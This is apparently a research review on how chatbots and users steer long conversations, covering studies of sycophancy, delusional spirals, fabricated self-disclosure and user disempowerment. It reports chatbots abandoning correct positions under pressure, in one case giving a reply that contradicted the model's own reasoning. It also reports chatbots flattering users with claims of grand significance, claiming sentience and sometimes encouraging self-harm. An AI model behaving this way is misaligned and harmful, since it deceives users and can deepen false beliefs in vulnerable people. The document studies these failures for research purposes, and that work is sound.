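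Day steered conversations in two ways. In one mode, it asked follow-up questions about a subject and persisted when people tried to deflect them. In the other, it followed people's cues more readily but also got "bored" and changed the subject at random. The researchers switched everyone from the first mode to the second on 22 July and back on 22 August, so 18 of the 22 participants experienced both. The study wasn't intended to test which mode worked better, and it couldn't have done so, because the mode depended on the date and many participants knew Day better by the time it changed.

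Afterwards, each participant went through their chats with a researcher, looked at extracts from other people's, and finally saw Day's goals and its hidden profile of them. Half of them said Day had sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because of its questions. "I was just responding to Day, who had more control," one said. Another said Day had dragged her back to talking about law school after she tried to change the subject. A third complained that Day, in its topic-changing mode, moved on "every 5 answers".

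Some participants took back control of the conversation. One answered Day's questions with questions of her own, and another began interviewing it. Others ended the session. But four people liked Day's initiative, and one of them thought it asked better follow-up questions than people do. Twelve participants acted on its suggestions, including a man who took his girlfriend to a bookshop. One woman said ChatGPT just agreed with her when she was upset, whereas Day changed the subject, which changed her train of thought.

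Participants often misunderstood why Day behaved as it did. After one woman mentioned trauma, Day told her it was bored, and she took this as a sign of resilience and chose her topics accordingly. Another participant believed that Day had learned not to probe too deeply, then found out that its topic-changing mode never probed deeply. All 22 saw their conversations differently once they knew about Day's goals, though one compared Day to a vacuum cleaner, which you can use without knowing how it works. Sixteen still felt that Day had adapted to them.

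Day led the conversation, but it arguably gave little back. Its goals were largely to find out more about the participant, so someone who only answered its questions was still just reacting to it. Day also made up what it revealed about itself. For example, it told one participant that it had just eaten leftover pizza. Five people objected to such claims, and one said that she would have felt more immersed if Day had admitted that it couldn't eat lunch.

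These findings come from interviews, and the researchers did not count who opened topics or made requests. The participants were mostly in their twenties, were paid, and knew that researchers might read their chats. The study did not set out to measure dependence, so it can't show whether a chatbot that takes the lead makes people more or less dependent.

### How good are the other markers?

**Topics.** Two trained analysts can usually agree on who opened a topic. In *Effect of right hemispheric damage on structured spoken conversation*, the analysts agreed about 97.5% of the time on openings and 95.6% on switches. Counts of who opened topics are harder to interpret, because the software often determines who goes first and who stops. An ordinary chatbot replies to every message, so the user has to end the conversation. Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025), in *DiscussLLM*, trained a model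 to choose between speaking and staying silent in group discussions, but they tested it only on discussions written by another model. Language models may be slow to leave a topic. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that words from the opening turns persisted longer in conversations written by models than in conversations between people.

**Earlier threads.** Counting returns to an earlier subject requires identifying which turn each message answers. In *Computational Analysis of Conversation Dynamics through Participant Responsivity*, Hughes, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to do this and compared its answers with human annotations. They also used it to assess whether each response had any substance. Conversations long enough to have earlier threads are hard to find. The median conversation in WildChat, the collection used in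 much of the research on convergence, has two turns, according to *ThoughtTrace* (2026).

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) follows debates on 50 controversial topics and records the positions of both the person and the chatbot at every turn, which can show who gives way after an objection. Counting disagreements shows only who objects. A chatbot that objects once and then adopts the user's view has done less to correct the user than its first objection would suggest.

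A count of supportive remarks can make a chatbot look more responsive than it is. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) compared human supporters with older models, including GPT-4, in emotional-support conversations. Human supporters repeated a tactic in their next turn about 27% of the time. The models did so at roughly twice that rate, although ordinary measures of repeated wording did not show the difference. Some users also offer support to chatbots. Users of the companion app Replika sometimes show concern for its supposed well-being, but students return less support to a chatbot than to a peer.

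More research links questions and disclosure to outcomes, but mostly to how much people engage. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* reviews studies which found that well-aimed follow-up questions increase engagement and disclosure, and that people disclose more, and feel more intimacy and enjoyment, when a chatbot discloses something about itself. A company might count all of these effects as successes, but they could equally be early steps towards dependence.

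In the table, "none found" means that no known study relates the marker to an outcome for the user, though one may exist. None of the tests listed measured dependence or loneliness.

| Marker | In a transcript | How to count it | What else could produce it | Tested against an outcome for the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | One party's questions and requests decide what the other says next | Share of turns in control, or difference in initiative-response scores | One party has the facts, or the task assigns roles | Only between people: Core and colleagues found no relation to learning |
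| Opening and closing topics | "Anyway, how is your sister?" | Each party's share of new topics and of endings | Software that decides who goes first, or an instruction to change topics | None found |
| Asking and following up | A question about the last answer | Questions per turn, and the share that build on an answer | Confusion, or a habit of ending every reply with a question | With chatbots, for engagement and disclosure. Between people, Graesser and Person (1994) found that students who asked more questions did worse in exams early in a course, while a larger share of searching questions went with better results later |
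| Returning to earlier threads | "Did you ever ring the doctor?" | Share of turns that respond to something before the last message | Stored notes or a scripted goal | Only for how personal and supportive the chatbot seems |
| Objecting | "Your lease may not allow that" | Objections per plan or opinion, and who changes position afterwards | A misunderstanding, a safety rule or an instruction to argue | None found |
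| Disclosing | "I left my own choir two winters ago" | Number of personal statements and how private they are | Invented experiences, or an instruction to seem human | For felt intimacy and enjoyment |
| Offering support | "Do you want me to come with you?" | Number of supportive turns and how varied they are | Politeness or stock phrases | None found |
| Sharing turns and words | Both parties speak about as often and as long | Each party's share of turns, words or speaking time | Difficulty speaking, slow typing or a wordy model | Between people, Core and colleagues found that students with a larger share of the words learned more. With an AI, Scheinberg and colleagues found no link between speaking time and satisfaction |

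## What happens over a long conversation when the chatbot only follows the user?

A chatbot that only follows its user can't correct him. That may not matter over a few turns, but over weeks the chatbot could become more agreeable as its record of the user grows, and the user could start to treat its agreement as evidence that he is right.

### Does agreement grow?

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 38 American students a chatbot for two weeks. The students asked it whatever they would normally ask one, in a single continuous conversation, and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these conversations to five language models and asked each model for advice on ten personal conflicts. All ten came from a Reddit forum, where members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. A reply counted as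 sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person was in the wrong.

For comparison, the models also answered with either no earlier conversation or a *memory profile*, a summary of the user that a language model wrote from the two weeks of chat. The last two columns of the table give changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no earlier conversation | Change with the full conversation | Change with a memory profile |
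|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in roughly 75% of cases, up from 30%. Oddly, the profile had a larger effect than the whole conversation it summarised. One likely reason is that it came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than anything the model had learned about the student.

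Another result also suggests that knowledge of the user isn't the main cause. The researchers filled the context with machine-written conversations that had nothing to do with the student, and agreement still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Jain told Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. (Llama's figures are the least reliable, because it answered with gibberish after 38% of the students' conversations and the researchers had to drop those.)

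The content of the conversation did matter for explanations of politics. The students rated how closely the model's explanations of ten policy topics matched their own views. Having the conversation in context made no difference by itself, but when the model could work out a student's views, its explanations moved towards them by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

This experiment compares models with and without two weeks of context, but it doesn't trace agreement from day to day. The null result for GPT 5.1 means that agreement doesn't always grow. To study change within a conversation, researchers have mostly used simulated users who push back. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a test of medical questions, the sycophancy rate was 1.99% in single exchanges and 8.69% over several turns when the user offered no evidence.

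### Twenty-five rounds of disagreement

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested how language models respond when a user keeps defending a false belief. A language model played the user and argued, for instance, that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. It produced a new argument after every reply, for up to 25 exchanges. A judge, also a language model, scored each reply from 4, for firmly holding the correct position, to 0, for a *collapse*, in which the tested model stated the false belief as a general truth.

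The researchers used 100 questions that assumed a false claim and 100 that assumed a stereotype. The table gives the share of questions on which each model had collapsed by the fifth and the twenty-fifth exchange.

| Model | False facts, by 5 | False facts, by 25 | Stereotypes, by 5 | Stereotypes, by 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
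| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

These rates are high, but they can only rise as a conversation continues, because each run ended at the first collapse. A longer conversation gives the chatbot more opportunities to give in, so the rising rates don't show that it becomes more likely to do so with each exchange. Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed on 42 of the 100 factual questions in the first five exchanges. It then collapsed on 20 of the remaining 58 (34%) in the second five, 8 of 38 (21%) in the third, and 2 of 30 (7%) in the fourth. On the factual questions, all four models were less likely to collapse in the last five exchanges than in the first five, probably because they had already collapsed on the questions where they were easiest to sway. The same was true of the stereotypes, except for GPT-5.6 Terra, which had no collapses in the first five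 exchanges.

Few of the collapses happened because the model lacked the correct fact. These models failed to state it at the outset on only 2 to 8 of the 100 factual questions. Some of them also write out their reasoning before they reply, and in at least half of the collapses that the researchers could check, that reasoning still contained the correct position. In the traffic-light example, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a corrective note, but its reply left the note out.

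Emotional appeals seemed to work best. The tested model's position weakened after 44.3% of them, compared with 21.6% of plain objections. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have made emotional appeals when the tested model's position was already weakening. If the effect is real, it's a problem for people who confide in chatbots, since they make emotional appeals without meaning to.

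The test conversations are unusual, since hardly anyone argues about traffic lights 25 times in a row. The results also depend on how determined the user is. When Tang and colleagues replaced the adaptive user with a fixed script, DeepSeek's collapse rate over the first five exchanges fell from 50% to 20%.

### Can a chatbot disagree without being cold?

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) uses conversations closer to everyday life. Each of its 500 scenarios has five messages from a simulated user and five replies. To illustrate the scoring, the paper describes a team lead who is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline, suspects it was deliberate, and wants help drafting a complaint. A chatbot can fail her by accepting her unsupported suspicion or by ignoring her frustration. *FIGS* scores these failures separately because some earlier tests counted any sympathy as sycophancy.

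The test covered eight models from 2026, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With an ordinary prompt, Grok 4.6 was sycophantic least often, in 26.2% of the relevant scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 64.4%. Five of the eight models failed in roughly half or more. The most common failure was abandoning a sound position because the user insisted. The absolute rates are probably high by design, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that a test model had failed.

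Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds over the conversation, because 94% of the failures that the judge cited came after the first reply. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since four of the five replies come after the first, and 80% of failures would come after it even if they were spread evenly. The simulated user also can't push back until the chatbot has replied.

Telling the models to put accuracy first made them far less sycophantic. GPT-6-Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. But the models also became colder. In scenarios that tested how well they responded to the user's feelings, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, GPT-6-Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 1.8% to 12.8%.

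In a third prompt, the researchers asked the models to be both firm and warm. This reduced sycophancy to 8.2% in GPT-6-Astra and 24.9% in Gemini without making either model colder than before. The result shows that a chatbot can agree with users less without becoming less warm, but the researchers had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

### How agreement can become evidence

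None of these tests measured whether the chatbot's agreement changed what anyone believed. The more serious worry is a *delusional spiral*, a long exchange in which a user grows more and more confident of a false belief that the chatbot keeps affirming. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly.

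Their user is an ideal Bayesian, which means that she changes her mind by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about where it came from. Suppose she wonders whether a vaccine is dangerous. It is in fact safe, but she starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of the conversation then has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, and the chance that she voices a given opinion equals her belief in it. At 50%, she is as likely to say that she's worried as that she isn't.
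2. The chatbot finds two news items. Because the vaccine is safe, each item has a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being alarming. If the vaccine were dangerous, these chances would be the other way round.
3. The chatbot mentions one item. Some of the time it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, making it up if necessary. The rest of the time it picks one of the two items at random and reports it truthfully.
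4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth. The next round starts from her new belief.

Say that she voices a worry and the chatbot responds with an alarming item. By Bayes' rule, her belief that the vaccine is dangerous becomes:

> (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.60

If the same thing happens in the next round, she starts from 0.60 and gets:

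> (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 0.69

Each alarming item multiplies her odds that the vaccine is dangerous by 1.5, and each reassuring item divides them by 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more alarming items than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, even though it is safe.

With an honest chatbot this would almost never happen, because 60% of what it reports is reassuring whatever she thinks. With a sycophantic one, her belief affects what she hears next. When her belief is at 69%, she voices the worry 69% of the time, and a chatbot that is always sycophantic gives her an alarming item equally often. One that is sycophantic half the time gives her an alarming item about 55% of the time (half of 69% plus half of 40%), so even this chatbot is more likely to alarm her than to reassure her.

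For the half-sycophantic chatbot, the tipping point is a belief of 60%. Below that, the honest reports still tend to move her back towards the truth, and above it the conversation tends to move her further away. She could reach that point after two unlucky rounds. The chatbot in this model isn't trying to convince her of anything, and if she had started with a couple of confident remarks, the same loop would have helped her towards the truth.

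### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This was very rare with an honest chatbot. It was significantly more common when the chatbot was sycophantic 10% of the time, and it happened in half of all conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic. In that last case, no real information reached the user, so her first remark more or less decided what she ended up believing.

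The researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up items at random. It misled some users too, but fewer, because its errors didn't depend on their beliefs.

They then tried two remedies. The first was to stop the chatbot from making anything up, so it could only choose which true item to mention. Spirals became less common but still increased with sycophancy, because the chatbot could still choose the item that would please the user. Each item has a 40% chance of being alarming, so the chance that at least one of the two is alarming is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. A worried user therefore hears true but alarming news 64% of the time from a chatbot that always picks to please her, compared with 40% from an honest one.

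The other remedy was to warn the user. She knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, and she estimates during the conversation how sycophantic hers is. This helped more than the first remedy. Spirals were much rarer, though still more common than with an honest chatbot when sycophancy was between 10% and 50%. At higher levels they became rarer again, because constant flattery made the sycophancy easier to detect. Combining the remedies didn't eliminate the problem either. The warned user did worse with a chatbot that selected true items than with one that made things up, presumably because selective truth is harder to spot.

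How much of this applies to real conversations depends on the assumptions, probably most of all on the assumption that the user has no other source of information. She never calls a doctor or mentions the vaccine to her sister, and an independent opinion every few rounds could break the loop. She also discusses one yes-or-no question for 100 rounds, and in the basic version she never wonders why the chatbot keeps agreeing with her. The 50% starting point matters less. Chandra and colleagues report that a user who initially leans towards the truth spirals less often, but that the pattern stays the same.

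They say real people could resist no better than their ideal user. That seems right for reasoning but not for everything else. A real person can get bored, be stubborn or not take a chatbot very seriously, and any of these would protect him better than perfect logic. The model fits best when someone talks a lot to the chatbot and very little to other people.

### Do real people respond this way?

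Two experiments support different conclusions. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, started from a similar theory and tested it on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2, 4, 6 and guessed the rule behind it over three rounds, with a chatbot giving them a new sequence each time. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". A chatbot that follows this guess can offer 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, so the person learns nothing from it.

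With the ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% of participants found the rule. When the chatbot showed random even numbers, chosen regardless of the guess, 29.5% found it. Confidence rose about as much with the ordinary chatbot as with one instructed to confirm people's guesses. These results are close to what the theory predicts, although being wrong about a number puzzle for five minutes is very different from having a delusion.

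Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the opposite with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, chatted with an AI or didn't, and then decided. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who started out leaning in opposite directions, those who chatted with the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the AI would drive people apart.

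When the researchers made the AI even more sycophantic, this effect shrank, but people didn't end up further apart than they would have without the AI. Those who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less often. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect flattery adjust for it and keep the useful information.

What the chatbot contributed may explain the difference between the experiments. In the puzzle, most of the ordinary chatbot's examples couldn't prove people wrong. In the decision experiment, the chatbot favored the user's side but still brought up facts and counterarguments, and people's choices converged more when a larger share of its arguments went against them. A chatbot that flatters someone but also tells him something he didn't know isn't only following him. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens after months of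 agreement, when a person may have grown attached to the chatbot.

### The chat logs of 19 people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) took the closest look at such conversations in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected the chat histories of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some had answered a public call, and others came through journalists or a support group, the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but some people exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. About four in five chats were with GPT-4o.

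Nine logs involved home-made scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of whether the AI was sentient. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. One participant died by suicide.

The researchers read samples of the messages and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do. There were 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand, so a language model then read each one, along with the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted. On 560 messages that people also labelled, the model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Its reliability varied widely between codes and was close to chance when judging whether the chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities.

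| What the message contained | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot: any of six kinds of sycophancy | More than 70% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot: a claim that the user or their ideas have grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot: a summary of what the user said, to signal understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot: a claim or suggestion that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
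| User: delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

Moore and colleagues also give the first figure as more than 80%. Not all of this is flattery, since good listeners also summarise what someone has said. The claims of grand significance are harder to excuse. In one, the chatbot told a user that his idea was the kind that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP". The chatbot claimed or implied sentience in 18 of the 19 logs, and all 19 users treated it as sentient at some point.

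The chatbot also often followed users in dangerous directions. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases. It did better with the 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. Claims of grand significance also predicted longer conversations. It is unclear whether these behaviours kept people talking, because someone who is already absorbed is more likely both to declare love and to stay. Once a user had expressed romantic interest,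 the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience.

These percentages come only from 19 people who were in the study because something had gone wrong. Nobody has applied the same codes to people who talked to GPT-4o just as much and came to no harm. If the chatbot also called those people's ideas historic in 37.5% of its messages, its praise wouldn't explain why some users were harmed and others weren't.

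### Did the chatbot cause the delusions?

Perhaps these people were already becoming ill, and the illness led both to the belief and to the hours spent discussing it. People have also formed delusions about radio and television, which can't agree with them. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses or medical histories to test this explanation. Some reported cases involve people with no known history of mental illness. Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. By then he was also taking its advice on drugs and family. However, his case doesn't show whether the others were already becoming ill.

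Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of messages in logs from 19 people, recruited in the same way, to estimate how much each delusional message raised the odds of another one, from either party, and how quickly the effect faded. Their statistical model fitted the logs clearly better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. If the chatbot were merely echoing an illness that was developing on its own, its messages shouldn't have helped to predict what the user would write next.

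A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the larger one. The chatbot's earlier messages had the largest effect overall, on its own later messages. This effect took about two and a half turns to fade by half, and it built up as delusional messages accumulated.

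This chatbot seems to have done more than follow the user. It apparently took the idea from the user and then kept it going, partly by staying consistent with what it had already written. The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation can't do this, because it responds only to the user's latest opinion. A real chatbot may keep repeating earlier conclusions even when the user begins to doubt them.

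None of this proves that the chatbot caused the delusions. A person might write more and more delusional messages during a bad week while the chatbot echoes each one. The echoes would then help predict the next message without having caused it. An experiment could settle this, but it would mean trying to induce delusions in people. A more argumentative chatbot also might not have prevented the harm, since Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. Illness and agreement could also act together. Mild delusional ideas are fairly common, and they become a clinical problem largely because of how convinced and preoccupied the person becomes, and constant agreement might increase that conviction and preoccupation.

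We also can't estimate from the logs how often this happens. According to Chandra and colleagues, the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases. Moore and colleagues mention a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. To turn these counts into a rate, we would need to know how many affected people never came forward and how many people had conversations of this kind. ChatGPT alone has about a billion weekly users, so even a very rare harm could affect many people.

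### Do newer models do the same?

Most of these conversations were with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) had raters compare GPT-4o with GPT-5 in conversations with simulated delusional users. One rater noted that GPT-4o became "more and more sycophantic" as a conversation went on, and another that GPT-5 calmed the user's more delusional impulses. GPT-5 wasn't consistent, though, and in one case it redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence.

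*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real conversations. The researchers took 589 excerpts, most of them close to 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 users. They gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and scored its reply. The original chatbots' replies in these excerpts contained delusional content 86.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

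Part of that improvement arises because the researchers chose stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o itself scored only 50.3% when they ran it again. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer measure of progress, and it's still large. Not every developer has made similar progress, as a version of Grok 4.20 gave delusional replies about 70% of the time.

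The researchers also varied how much of the earlier conversation the model could see. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more messages in the context. Each additional 100 messages added about 4 percentage points to the rate of replies that shared the user's delusions, and about 6 to the rate of replies that encouraged a personal bond, such as by presenting the chatbot as a friend or lover. Sycophancy, which here meant things like praise and claims of grand significance, didn't measurably change.

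## What happens when the user only follows the chatbot?

A user who only follows the chatbot asks it what to think, say or do and then acts on the answer. This isn't in itself a sign that something has gone wrong, since people also follow doctors, solicitors and satnavs, usually with good results. The worry is that the user ends up acting on judgements they wouldn't have made themselves.

### What 1.5 million conversations contain

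In the largest study of this pattern, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They were looking for *disempowerment*, which they define as a person's beliefs becoming inaccurate, or their judgements or actions coming to conflict with their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the study mostly measures the potential for three kinds of harm:

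- **Reality distortion.** The chatbot confirms or supplies false beliefs, or claims to know things it can't, such as what a user's partner is secretly thinking.
- **Value judgement distortion.** The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, for instance by asking it whether he is a good person.
- **Action distortion.** The user leaves it to make personal decisions or carry them out, for instance by having it write to an ex-partner.

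To protect privacy, language models read the conversations, using a tool called Clio. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and described what the user and the chatbot had each done. Finally, the software grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of long quotations. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings they were checked against. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since "moderate" is within one level of everything except "none".

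The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion is the most common kind of distortion at the lower levels and the rarest at the severe level. Perhaps few people hand over most of their decisions to a chatbot, though many hand over one. But a severe rating requires outsourcing many decisions in different areas of life, and the researchers saw only one conversation at a time, so they could easily have missed people who do this across several.

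The averages also combine topics with very different rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of the total.

The researchers looked separately for signs that harm had already happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found signs of actual reality distortion in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, signs of actual action distortion in about 1 in 5,600, and no cases of actual value judgement distortion. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

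Some of these users weren't following the chatbot. In cases of reality distortion, the user typically brought a theory and the chatbot agreed with it, as in a delusional spiral, and most of these conversations escalated. In the other two kinds, the user typically asked for a verdict or a script and accepted it. Most of those conversations didn't escalate, and the user just came back with the next decision.

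### How such a conversation unfolds

The following example is a composite of behaviour described in the study's summaries, with a few invented details.

A man pastes a message from a woman he is seeing into a chatbot and asks how to reply. The chatbot writes the reply, including the emoji, and tells him to wait three or four hours before sending it. He answers "perfect", sends it, and returns with her response. Sixty exchanges later, he asks whether her slow replies are a form of manipulation. The chatbot says they are, tells him he deserves better, and drafts a confrontational message. He sends that too, and she blocks him. He then writes to the chatbot that "it wasn't me" and that he should have trusted his intuition.

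By Walker and Whittaker's rules, the man controls this conversation, because he asks the questions and the chatbot answers them. He also supplies the subject and the woman's messages, but no view of his own about what to say to her or what her silence means. Counting initiatives would therefore miss this kind of following.

The chatbot never pressed him to do anything he hadn't asked about. Anthropic describes users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting". The description is fair, but it shouldn't be read as holding users responsible, since a developer can influence whether its chatbot obliges.

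### The four amplifying factors

Sharma and colleagues also rated each conversation for four *amplifying factors*, which are not harmful in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely.

| Factor | Meaning | A severe example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority projection | Treating the chatbot's judgement as superior to one's own | Calling it "Master" and asking permission for routine decisions | 1 in 3,900 |
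| Attachment | A strong emotional bond with it | Treating it as a spouse, with an anniversary | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | Needing it to function from day to day | Asking whether to shower or eat first | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability | Distress or upheaval that can impair judgement | Living with abuse or having suicidal thoughts | 1 in 300 |

The potential for disempowerment mostly rose with the severity of each factor. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, those with more severe factors were also more likely to contain signs of actual disempowerment. Authority projection and attachment had the strongest links to actual disempowerment.

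Someone in a crisis may plausibly ask for more direction and check it less. However, some of the association comes from how Sharma and colleagues defined their terms. Their example of moderate authority projection is "You know better than me", and their example of severe value judgement distortion is "I only trust your ethical guidance". People who say one will fairly often say the other. The same model also rated both from the same transcript, and a longer transcript gives it more chances to find either.

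The ratings for authority projection are especially doubtful. Severe cases were more common than moderate ones, which wasn't true of any other factor. Some of the flagged conversations were role-play, and in others the user made the chatbot say "Master".

### Do users like being told what to do?

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which also shares its text with Anthropic. The researchers analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average, whatever the kind of distortion.

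Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. This is partly a result of how such cases were identified, since regret was one of the signs. Users who had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

Developers use human preferences to train chatbots, which could encourage the behaviour. To test this, Sharma and colleagues used a model trained to predict which replies people prefer to select from up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts, which they had picked as likely to lead a chatbot to take over. Selecting replies this way did not reduce the share that were disempowering or increase it much. Training of this kind may not encourage a chatbot to take over, but it doesn't seem to make it less likely to do so.

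Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year and rose sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A change of topics can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase continued for months. People may also have had fewer basic errors to complain about as the models improved, so that personal conversations made up more of what they rated. The trend is therefore weak evidence that users in general were handing over more of their judgement.

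### How often do people act on the advice?

People often say they follow a chatbot's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those people said they had followed its advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said so.

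These numbers are less striking because 59.5% of the comparison group, who had only chatted about their hobbies, also reported following the chatbot's advice. The advice was mostly sound, and the researchers' software replaced any reply it flagged as potentially harmful. The trial shows that people are willing to follow reasonable suggestions, but it can't show whether they would have rejected bad ones.

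People may become more willing to follow a chatbot's advice as they use it more. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days, and each day they became slightly more inclined to act on its suggestions. In two of the three versions tested, people also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. However, every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

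People can think highly of an adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after consulting a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups.

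People might follow a chatbot partly because they see no point in arguing with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued against their view. Some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people described an AI's position as fixed, or said that it couldn't really hold an opinion.

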